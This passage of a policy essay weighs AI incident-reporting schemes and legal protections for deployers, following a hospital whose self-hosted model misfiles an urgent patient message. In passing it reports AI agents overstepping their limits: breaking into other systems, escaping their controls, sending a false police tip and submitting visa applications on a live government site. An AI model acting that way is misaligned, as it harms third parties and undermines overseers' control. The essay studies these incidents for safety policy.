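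Members would also have to preserve evidence. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, logs, configurations, and the versions of the model and its safeguards among the records SAFE might ask for. This requirement could be the draft's most useful feature for self-hosted models. But it would make membership expensive for a hospital that keeps few logs, and the records could contain patients' messages.

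SAFE looks more like an accident investigation than like NASA's reporting system, because it focuses on completed break-ins, preserved evidence and published findings. NASA's system excludes accidents, and its analysts work from written reports and do not collect flight recorders. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened the draft to public comment, cites NASA's system as an example but describes it as a way to analyse flight accidents. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, told Axios that SAFE would follow NASA's model and compared the software surrounding an AI agent to a flight recorder.

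The plan to publish differs greatly from NASA's practice. A pilot's report stays confidential, whereas a SAFE member would be expected to publish an account of its own failure a month later, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft. Members might invoke those constraints often, but if they still published half the time, d, the chance that a report exposes its author in the rule for when deployers report, would be 50%. With a 1% chance of outside discovery and a loss of $1 million after reporting, as in the last row of the earlier table, the deployer would have $50,000 in favour of reporting and $525,000 against it, so it would stay silent.

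A deployer has more reason to report a break-in, because the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did. According to Mboizi (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*, the company had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's security team got in touch. If the chance of discovery is 60%, the deployer has about $2.4 million in favour of reporting and $820,000 against it, so it reports. SAFE's rules could therefore work for the failures its drafters had in mind and still discourage reports of failures that only the deployer can see.

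### Whether firms will share without a safe harbour

SAFE has no formal safe harbour to shield companies from legal consequences when they disclose an incident. Its organisers think companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already exchange information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

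Soriano may be right about the companies he has spoken to. But they had chosen to join or were considering it, and supporting a draft carries little risk, whereas a candid report could, as Hoefer points out, help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The surveys of concealed breaches suggest that many security professionals keep quiet despite their field's habit of sharing. Soriano's prediction will be easier to judge once a member has had to report something embarrassing that nobody else knew about.

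Industry schemes can be given legal protection. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes a new FAA order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups. A government could protect SAFE's reports in a similar way without running SAFE itself.

### Who would control SAFE

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, once flew through a corner of controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He reported himself to NASA because it was a public institution that could not punish him and had no commercial stake. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he supports SAFE's aims but objects that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run the system, and governments would attend only as "non-controlling observers".

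Accascina wants public-interest institutions, such as the OECD, to help define SAFE's categories of incident and distribute its lessons, but he does not want governments to take SAFE over or see confidential reports. He wants this settled before a pilot begins, while the categories can still be changed. As a warning, he cites the internet's naming system, which private organisations took the lead in running after 1998. He estimates that the arrangement needed nearly twenty years to gain international legitimacy.

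His criticism combines three properties of NASA that a designer can separate. NASA was a public body, it had no enforcement powers, and it had no commercial interests. Pilots did not trust the FAA, which was also public, so public ownership cannot have been enough. The other two properties probably mattered more to pilots, and a well-run non-profit could have both. Public status helps in other ways, because a public body can have a duty to serve non-members and a legal basis for its confidentiality.

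The alliance has tried to reduce NVIDIA's influence. It moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and Techzine reported that NVIDIA was stepping back so that no single vendor would steer it. The Linux Foundation proposes that no vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. But members still share interests under a neutral host. Much of NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes members' security tools, many of them free and open-source. A body that recommends safeguards may come to give priority to problems its members' tools can solve if most of those members make safeguards.

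Members also have a stake in open-weight models. Mboizi quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the alliance exists because closed AI hindered Hugging Face's investigation while an open-weight model helped contain the intrusion. Red Hat presents its work on SAFE alongside its support for open weights. A self-hosting hospital could therefore expect the alliance to receive its report sympathetically, but the alliance might be reluctant to publicise a pattern of failures found only in downloaded models. SAFE has published no findings, so there is no evidence yet of bias either way.

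A hospital would have a more immediate worry about who reads its report. The Linux Foundation describes the analysis as collaborative. If members' employees read one another's reports, a hospital would be disclosing its mistakes to its software suppliers, and a bank would be disclosing its own to rivals. Capital One and Visa are both members. An independent staff bound to secrecy would be safer, but it would cost more and might know less about the systems involved.

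Accascina also demands that reports stay confidential while lessons become public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. Most organisations that download a model will never join the alliance, and without public lessons they would keep repeating failures that its members already understand. In reply, a reader named Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, and asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina conceded that this was a good point and answered that a common record would be better than none.

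### Whether the hospital and its developer could use SAFE

The proposed membership includes deployers and enterprise customers, so a hospital could join and file reports. But SAFE may not want a report about a misfiled message. The list of mandatory reports covers agents that intrude on other systems or expose confidential information, and this model did neither. The Linux Foundation's announcement refers more broadly to AI operational failures, so SAFE might accept the report as a voluntary one.

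The model's developer might not hear about a failure, because SAFE would notify affected organisations, and after a break-in those are mainly the victims. A developer in the alliance could presumably learn of the failure through the joint analysis, but others would depend on whatever SAFE published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all outside the alliance when SAFE appeared in August. Their absence matters to a self-hosting hospital if one of them trained the model it runs. It also leaves SAFE without some of the companies that have the most experience of agents escaping their controls.

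SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed the draft as a current request for comments. By early December, the alliance did not seem to have announced a launch date or set up a way to file reports.

### The developers' exchange

One exchange already reaches developers directly, but customers cannot use it. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three permitted subjects: exploitable weaknesses, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety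 and security purposes, and the Forum has built legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

The narrow scope helps explain why rivals were willing to join, since each company knows who will read its information and what they may do with it. The Forum reports that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms in its first year, but it does not describe or count them. The members also assess the results, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the exchange works.

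A hospital could tell a developer in the Forum about its misfiled message and hope that the developer shared the problem with the other members. But an ordinary sorting error has little in common with the jailbreaks, stolen models and dangerous capabilities that members share information about. The Forum plans to admit more frontier AI companies and explore sharing with governments, so its expansion would not obviously include hospitals.

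The Frontier Model Forum's experience offers a warning about combining information sharing with regulatory reporting. The Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report to a regulator. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other less serious events, and said in slides from May 2026 that it has no part in mandatory reporting. Wider mandates would burden its members, so the advice is convenient for them, but it is consistent with aviation's experience.

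### MITRE's incident sharing

A self-hosting customer can most easily report to the scheme run by the non-profit MITRE. Anyone can submit a report through its website, which it launched with more than 15 companies, including the hospital operator HCA Healthcare (MITRE, 2024). The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks. MITRE shares anonymised reports with a group of trusted contributors, and organisations that submit a report are considered for membership of that group. A hospital that reports can therefore gain access to other organisations' reports, which raises b, the benefit of reporting.

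*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) calls the scheme a "safe space" and compares it to an aviation database that MITRE also operates. It says useful details include the affected system, its users, how the incident was detected, and the attacker. The hospital's report of a misfiled message would be unusual because it would have no attacker to describe.

MITRE's later work also leans towards attacks. For 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the part of MITRE that runs the scheme, planned to share anonymised information about both attacks and failures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the wider project had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques that attackers use against AI, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 defences to a public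 knowledge base, and had helped to produce its first rapid response report on an emerging incident. Cunningham and Dotter do not give the number of incidents that organisations had reported. The project's partners include banks, security companies and other large firms, whose security teams need a catalogue of attacks. Meeting that need is reasonable, but it shows how a body with a broad remit can end up concentrating on its partners' problems.

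The developer of the hospital's model would receive the report only if it belonged to the trusted group. Microsoft is a partner, so it may well see such reports. Other developers could read the public knowledge base but would have to recognise their own model in an anonymised case. Private partners fund the centre, so it avoids annual disputes over public funding, but the partners can leave. MITRE's promise of confidentiality would not by itself prevent a court from demanding a report.

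### The proposed Reporting Hub

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an AI Incident Reporting Hub comes closest to NASA's arrangement. The plan, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), would house the hub at NIST, which sets standards but does not enforce them. Companies, researchers and the public could file voluntary reports, so a hospital that runs AI on its own systems would qualify. Its report could cover harm or a plausible risk of harm, which would include the misfiled message. People who file could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

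Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to its data. They could refuse, but they would lose that access. This arrangement avoids rewarding hospitals that stay silent, but it could delay warnings that would protect their patients, so the hub would need an exception for urgent dangers.

The proposal from Croxton and colleagues differs from NASA's system in how staff could share reports. NASA passes on named reports only when they concern crimes or accidents. The hub's staff could share incidents with other agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution against organisations that came forward. A hospital's lawyers would see little benefit in reporting to a body that cannot fine the hospital but may pass the report to one that can. Robusto,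 in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, argues that a law creating the hub could guarantee strict confidentiality. To reassure the hospital, that law would have to limit sharing within the government as well as disclosure to the public.

The hub might not tell the developer either. Its main purpose is to give officials evidence for standards and rules. A developer could gain access by contributing its own reports, but it would see only what other contributors agreed to share. NASA has alerted an engine's manufacturer to a problem, but the plan does not require the hub to alert a developer to a failure involving its model.

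Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They based this on the budgets of other federal programmes rather than on an expected number of reports. If the hub received 4,000 reports a year, about as many as NASA receives from railroads, each would cost between $2,500 and $6,250. NASA spends about $750 on each railroad report. Some of the difference is understandable because the hub would have to cover every industry that uses AI. But if it received few reports at first, it would look expensive while it was still trying to establish itself.

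A publicly funded hub would depend on politicians instead of AI companies. In September 2024 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that required only a report on how to establish an incident database, and Congress does not seem to have created the hub since. NIST is gaining some experience of receiving reports through its new channel for incidents during AI training and evaluation, but a hospital running a finished model needs a different service.

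### Matching the recipient to the failure

A public body without enforcement powers looks like the best recipient for reports of ordinary failures such as the misfiled message, provided that the law keeps the reports from enforcement agencies and requires the body to notify developers. It can serve hospitals that belong to no association, and it need not favour one company's models or products. An industry association may be a better recipient for reports of break-ins, because the victim often already knows about the break-in and speed matters more than secrecy.

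Until a suitable public body exists, a hospital can file with MITRE. It could also report through the patient safety organisations that American hospitals already use, if one of them agreed to remove identifying details and forward a copy. The hospital would then not have to trust a new AI body with its name. But each extra handover takes time, and the organisation may remove a detail that the developer needs to identify the fault, so it would have to know how to tell such details from those that identify the hospital.

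## Deciding what a report protects its author from

Before the hospital files anything, its lawyer will ask who could get the report and what they could do with it. A regulator could base a fine on it. The patient's lawyers could read it to a jury. A journalist could request a copy from a public body, and shareholders in a listed hospital company could complain that the company had not told them about the failure. The software supplier could use it against the hospital in a dispute over blame. Each of these risks requires a different protection, and no single authority can grant them all.

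| Who might act against the deployer | Protection | Who can grant it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that reads the report | Use restriction | The regulator or a legislature | Enforcement based on other evidence |
| A regulator that learns of the failure elsewhere | Sanction waiver | The regulator or a legislature | A finding that the deployer broke a rule |
| A patient or other private plaintiff | Evidentiary privilege | Usually a legislature | The lawsuit, and evidence from other records |
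| Somebody requesting public records | Records exemption | A legislature | Leaks, and copies outside government |
| Investors | Privilege and a records exemption, in part | A legislature | Any duty to tell the market about the failure |
| The developer or software supplier | Contractual promise | That company | Companies that have promised nothing |

A regulator's promise to limit how it uses reports binds only that regulator, unless a law extends it to others. Pilots worry mainly about the FAA, but a hospital answers to health inspectors, privacy regulators and sometimes the agency that oversees medical devices, and any of them could use a report in ways the others had promised not to. A scheme for many industries would need a law, because separate agreements with every regulator would leave gaps.

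The records exemption matters only if a public body receives the report. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so nobody could use it to get a report from MITRE or SAFE, the proposed industry exchange. A public body needs an exemption like the one in California's AI law, SB 53, which keeps developers' reports of critical safety incidents from being disclosed under the state's public-records act. A non-profit would still need privilege to resist a court order.

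A scheme can keep its reports from shareholders, but a company must still tell them about a failure that affects their investment. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed American companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors. A sorting error would rarely come close to that threshold. If shareholders sued, privilege would stop them from citing the report to prove what managers knew.

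The developer's promise needs no legislation. The developer would promise not to use a report as evidence against its author, cancel a licence because of it or try to work out who wrote it. A hospital that downloaded the model may not have signed anything, but the developer could add the promise to the licence that comes with the weights. Any software company between the developer and the hospital would have to make the same promise, and release the hospital from any clause that forbids it to discuss the product's faults.

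### Why aviation's waiver would not be enough

The FAA's waiver does not protect against private lawsuits, which are likely to be the larger part of a hospital's loss. Suppose a misfiled message costs the hospital $4 million if it comes to light: $2.5 million for the lawsuit, $500,000 for a fine and $1 million in lost business. Suppose also that the lawsuit would cost $3 million if the patient's lawyers had the hospital's report, because it contains the hospital's own account of what went wrong. With a waiver, reporting saves the hospital the $500,000 fine but adds $500,000 to the lawsuit, so the hospital loses $4 million either way. If filing costs $20,000 and brings benefits worth $10,000, as in the earlier table, the hospital never reports, however likely outsiders are to discover the failure.

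Adding privilege brings the cost of the lawsuit back to $2.5 million and the total loss after reporting to $3.5 million. If one report in a hundred exposes its author, the hospital now reports when the chance of outside discovery is above about 8%. That is an improvement, but most of a self-hosted model's errors probably have a lower chance of being discovered. At a 1% chance, the hospital would report only if the scheme's warnings and other benefits were worth at least about $50,000 to it.

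### What privilege covers

Privilege usually protects the report but not the facts in it. The US Supreme Court made this distinction for conversations between lawyers and clients in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A client can refuse to reveal what they told their lawyer, but cannot refuse to reveal a fact merely because they told the lawyer about it. Without this limit, a hospital could withhold any evidence by mentioning it in a report.

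Congress made a similar distinction for reports of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps companies' reports to the government, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of court, but it does not shield the companies' other records. The act also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and limits how regulators may use them. It therefore combines three of the protections in the table, but it covers attacks rather than a model's mistakes.

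American law on medical devices is a closer precedent because it covers hospitals reporting on products that others made. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and private parties cannot use the report in a civil lawsuit unless its author knew it contained false information. However, software that sorts messages may not count as a medical device.

Suppose that a law of this kind covered the hospital's AI report, and that the patient's clot travelled to her lungs over the weekend. The hospital files its report on Wednesday, and she later sues. Her lawyers could still obtain:

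- her message, with the times when it arrived and when the nurse opened it;
- the log entry showing the label "routine", with the model's version and the instructions it was following that evening;
- the results of any tests the hospital ran before it started using the model;
- emails in which staff had complained about earlier mistakes;
- the contract with the software supplier;
- sworn testimony from the nurse and the technician, including when each of them learned of the error.

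The patient's lawyers could not obtain the report, its drafts or the hospital's correspondence with the scheme's analysts. They would also have no right to any analysis the hospital ran only for the report, such as a search of the logs that found 11 similar errors in the previous month. The patient's expert could ask to repeat the search, but the patient would have to pay for it, and the hospital would object that the logs contain other patients' messages. If the technician had rewritten the model's instructions on Tuesday, the patient's lawyers could probably find that out, although US federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

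The patient can therefore still establish when the hospital knew by asking the technician under oath. She loses a ready-made explanation of the failure and perhaps some help in finding where to look. That loss matters most before any lawsuit, because a patient who doesn't know that software sorted her message has no reason to consult a lawyer.

Her position also depends on whether the records survive. Privilege never covered the logs, but if the hospital deletes them after 30 days, the report may be the only remaining account of what the model did. A scheme could prevent this by protecting a report only if its author keeps the original records. The deployer's lawyers may also try to exploit privilege by labelling every internal document as preparation for a report. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that organisations keep tamper-resistant logs,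 analyse root causes and write after-action reports. A company that follows it will produce many candid documents, and a court would have to decide which of them were written solely for the scheme.

### What the protection should exclude

If a scheme protected every report, organisations could escape punishment for anything by reporting it. Most schemes therefore exclude crimes, deliberate acts, serious harm, repeated failures or late reports, and people can exploit every one of these exclusions.

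Few people would accept that filing a report could stop a prosecution, so the protection has to exclude crimes. With AI, it is hard to tell what counts as a crime. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and that no responsible party is obvious when an AI system acts by itself. If an employee had encouraged a break-in, the deployer could therefore claim that the agent had acted by itself. Prosecutors, on the other hand, could interpret the exclusion broadly. Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could argue that the company that created an AI system recklessly or knowingly allowed its misconduct. If the mere possibility of a crime removed protection, lawyers would advise against reporting any break-in. The exclusion would deter fewer reports if it covered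 only those describing a person's criminal act, and if the scheme's own staff made that judgement when the report arrived.

Excluding deliberate acts from protection stops a hospital from running a model it knows to be unsafe and escaping punishment by filing a form after each injury. But an organisation can easily deny intent, particularly if its managers avoid writing decisions down or asking how often the model is wrong. The exclusion can also apply to careful hospitals. For example, a hospital whose staff misfile 1 in 100 urgent messages might switch to a model because it misfiled only 1 in 200 in tests. The hospital would be knowingly accepting some errors, and if a regulator treated its tests as proof of intent, other hospitals would learn not to test. It would be safer to exclude only acts that the deployer knew to be unlawful, or knew to be more dangerous than the practice they replaced.

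Serious harm is the hardest exclusion to copy from aviation. NASA can turn accidents away because the NTSB investigates them, but AI has no equivalent investigator. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends creating one. Until one exists, a scheme that refused cases of serious harm would turn away the most informative failures with nowhere else to send them. Deployers could also get round the exclusion by filing before the harm occurred (the misfiled message was still only a near miss on Friday evening) or by describing a patient's stay in hospital as a precaution. One compromise would be to withhold the waiver after serious harm but keep the use restriction and the privilege. The regulator could then fine the hospital on evidence it had gathered itself, and the patient could sue, while other hospitals would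 still receive the explanation of what went wrong.

A limit on repeated failures stops organisations from relying on the waiver instead of fixing their faults. The FAA looks back five years for any violation, which treats large organisations harshly. If a hospital has a 1% chance each year that a regulator finds a violation, it has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. A group of 40 equally careful hospitals has a 13% chance, because 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Such a group might put each hospital's model in a separate company to avoid this. A fairer rule would withdraw the waiver only if the same fault recurred after the hospital had had time to correct it. Hospitals could evade that rule by describing an old fault in new words, so the recipient would need enough technical detail to recognise it. Whatever the rule, the use restriction should still apply after repeated failures, or hospitals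 will stop reporting just as a pattern emerges.

Deadlines stop deployers from waiting to see whether anyone else notices, but it is hard to decide when they should start. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. Anthropic would have been far too late for a 10-day limit counted from the event, but might have met one counted from detection. Counting from the event punishes deployers who find failures by searching old logs, which a scheme should encourage them to do, but counting from detection favours those who never look. The FAA counts from the day the person knew or should have known, but it is far from clear what a hospital should have known from logs that nobody reads. A longer limit for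 failures that deployers find in their own logs would help. Short limits also lead people to file just in case, like the pilots whose airline handed out blank forms.

### How the scheme would fit with European law

The European Union's AI Act is the main AI law that requires deployers to report failures. It covers deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment, credit scoring and emergency medical triage. *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, or within two days if the incident seriously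 and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The misfiled message would fit this law fairly well. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to miss a condition. It also counts an illness that requires a hospital stay as serious harm. But if the nurse had caught the message on Friday, the hospital would have had no serious incident to report.

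The report might still not reach the model's developer. The act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that built its message sorter from a downloaded model could be both provider and deployer. It would report to the authorities, but Articles 26 and 73 would not require it to tell the organisation that trained the model. A hospital that bought its sorter but cannot reach the provider takes on the provider's reporting duties. If the sorter counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, and separate device rules cover injuries.

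None of this binds the hospital yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the act in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which might include some state-run hospitals.

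Providers' duty to report under Article 73 formally began on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so on a plain reading the duty will apply to almost nothing until December 2027.

These duties will not carry aviation's protections when they begin. Neither article waives penalties or limits how authorities may use a report, and Article 73 gives authorities seven days to take appropriate measures. The Commission's draft lists accountability as a purpose of the reports, alongside early warning. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley explains that the office alone will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for sectors such as law enforcement and finance. A hospital using somebody else's model would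 normally deal with a national authority.

A confidential scheme in Europe could therefore protect reports of near misses and minor failures, but it could not excuse a hospital from reporting serious ones to the authorities. The scheme should state this prominently on its form, or hospitals may think that filing in confidence has fulfilled their legal duty. A confidential report of a serious incident would still be useful because it could reach the model's developer and other hospitals, and Articles 26 and 73 do not provide for that.

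### How little American law requires of deployers

The United States has no federal law that generally requires organisations to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella list older laws that can apply to any company. All 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data, and federal rules add further requirements in health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents a system's safety by concealing known weaknesses. The breach laws would not apply to a message put in the wrong pile, because no data has leaked.

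The new state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models, so even a very large hospital group falls outside them. California's law applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Merken and Scarcella, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Matias and Zhang want reporting to reach further. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and no frontier developer would have seen that worm operating.

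The federal process that began in October 2026 also concerns developers. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the case prompted the first action of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then began work on a 120-day timetable, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

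The warning has little legal force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. Developers that depend on government contracts or goodwill may comply anyway, but a hospital running a downloaded model is unlikely to feel much pressure to do so. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies is also voluntary. It counts an agent's breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the developer was affected, but not if the main cause was an outsider who manipulated the agent.

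The task force may also be moving towards protection. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. If agencies agree, the result would resemble the FAA's waiver, which also leaves private plaintiffs free to sue. A policy without a statute is also easy to withdraw, as the FAA withdrew the immunity it had promised pilots around 1970.

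An American hospital's reports about its model would therefore be almost entirely voluntary, except for reports on medical devices. An American scheme would have few existing duties to fit around, but it also could not use a legal duty to persuade reluctant managers to report.

### Whether protection lets careless deployers escape

The main objection to these protections is that they favour the organisation that caused the harm over the person who suffered it. A careless hospital could escape a fine by reporting the failure, and the patient might never learn that software had delayed her treatment. Hospitals may also take less care to avoid mistakes if they expect to pay less for them.

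Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has made a political version of this argument about AI developers. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he refuses to let the government shield them from liability and tells them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". He says such protection would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

Privilege for a report leaves the patient her right to sue and most of her evidence, and Bessent was objecting to something much broader. His criticism applies better to some versions of a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposes safe harbours against liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework".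 This could mean only that nobody can sue a company for having filed a report, or it could also cover the failure that the report describes, which would let a careless company escape liability. A designer who wants public support should write the narrower meaning into the law.

Kolt and his co-authors also suggest ways to deter abuse. Under a mandatory system, regulators would penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, with help from independent auditors. Under a voluntary one, developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit would deter cheating without anyone having to use a report against its author, but a hospital with little to gain from the scheme probably wouldn't join.

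The usual answer to the objection is to separate learning from accountability. CSET recommends combining mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and reporting by the public, because each misses things on its own. It also recommends that an independent agency investigate significant incidents. A confidential report would then lead to warnings, while penalties and compensation would depend on mandatory reports, investigations and lawsuits. The patient could report her own case whether or not the hospital did.

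Separation has a drawback, because a regulator may have to ignore evidence of wrongdoing that a colleague has read. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) values reports of harm partly because existing regulators could use their powers to address the risks those reports reveal. A use restriction would block some of this, but a regulator could still write a new rule after reading a hundred anonymised reports of the same fault, and enforce the rule against everyone from then on.

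A GovAI brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, proposes combining protection with stricter accountability. It recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting, and that mandatory reporting extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them and shared the lessons. A developer that reported early might gain some leniency but could still face an investigation.

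A pilot is a sensible way to begin, since no existing scheme shows how AI companies would respond to a safe harbour. But GovAI's recommendations concern developers of frontier models, whose failures have often become known through victims, outside researchers or government evaluators. An investigator cannot look into a hospital's sorting error if nobody outside the hospital knows about it. If governments extended the plan to organisations that run AI on their own systems, stricter accountability would therefore do less to offset the leniency of the safe harbour.

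Defenders of protection can also reply, correctly, that a patient loses nothing when a hospital reports a failure it would otherwise have hidden. But a patient does lose when the hospital would otherwise have told them about the failure and now reports it only in confidence. Suppose that hospitals used to disclose 10 of every 100 harmful failures to the patients concerned. After a scheme opens, they report 40 in confidence but tell only 6 patients. The scheme's staff learn of at least 30 failures that nobody outside the hospitals would have known about before, but four fewer patients are told what happened to them.

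A law could guard against this by requiring a hospital to tell patients about a failure, whether or not the hospital files a report. England has required health-care providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents since 2014. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to inform people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. If that covered the message sorter, the patient would at least know software was involved, though not that it had made a mistake.

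A stricter rule, which protected a report only if the hospital had told the patient, could deter hospitals from reporting harmful failures. If half of the patients who were told went on to sue, then on the figures used above, a hospital with a 1% chance of outside discovery would face an expected cost of about $1.8 million from reporting, against an expected benefit of $50,000. The rule would not deter reports of near misses, because nobody was harmed.

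The objection therefore still mostly holds for harmful failures that only the deployer can see. If a scheme requires hospitals to tell patients as a condition of protection, it will receive few reports of these failures. Without that requirement, some reports will describe injuries that the patients never hear about. A separate duty to tell patients would remove the need to choose within the scheme, but a hospital willing to hide a failure from everyone can break that duty too.

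## Getting a usable report to the developer

Suppose the hospital tells the model's developer only that the model marked an urgent patient message as routine. An engineer there can do almost nothing with this report, because she doesn't know which release the hospital runs, what instructions it gave the model or whether the model received the whole message. If the hospital used the developer's own service, she could look up the exchange. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that OpenAI's users can attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint for this purpose. With a self-hosted copy, she has no record to look up, so the report has to contain everything she needs.

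### What an engineer needs to reproduce the failure

The table shows what a useful report of the misfiled message might contain. The entries are invented.

| Item | The hospital's entry | Why the engineer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The release's name and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file | Releases differ, and the checksum changes if anyone alters the weights |
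| Later training | The software supplier trained it further on medical text | The fault may have started there |
| Instructions | The full text the model received with each message | A badly worded rule can cause the error |
| Software and settings | The serving program, its version, the length limit and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words | The software may cut messages short, and a high temperature makes results vary |
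| Tools and data | None | The model may have relied on a faulty source |
| Example | An invented message that triggers the same error, with the label it received | She can run it herself |
| Expected result | "Urgent", because the symptoms suggest a blood clot | She may not know medicine |
| Frequency | 5 errors in 100 repeats | She needs to know how often to try |

People filling in forms could easily overlook the last row. A model that makes an error once in 20 attempts will usually respond correctly when the engineer tries the message. She has a 36% chance of seeing no error in 20 attempts (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and she needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the report doesn't give the rate, she may try the message five times, see nothing wrong and close the case.

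Few existing forms ask for all of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while MITRE's, which the hospital can use, has 53, 15 of them compulsory. A longer form saves the engineer time but discourages people from reporting.

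Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report give the exact version, links to public documentation and any settings that are not sensitive, while the developer or deployer keeps the complete logs for investigators who ask. This suits a hospital, whose logs are full of patients' messages, but it assumes that investigators can contact the hospital later. They can't if the scheme deletes the reporter's name, so the scheme's staff have to get what they need from the logs while they can still reach the hospital.

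### What agents add

A single message and its label are not enough to explain the failure of an AI agent, which may take dozens of steps. In September 2026, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report about an agent should record. Suppose the hospital replaces its sorter with an agent that reads each message, checks the patient's record, books an appointment and asks another agent to draft a reply. The patient with the swollen calf gets an appointment for the following week. To find out why, an investigator would want to see:

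- the text the agent produced while reasoning, which may show that it noticed the breathlessness and dismissed it;
- the data it read and wrote, including whether it opened the record of her recent operation;
- the tools it could use and those it did use, with the responses, since the calendar for urgent appointments may have returned an error;
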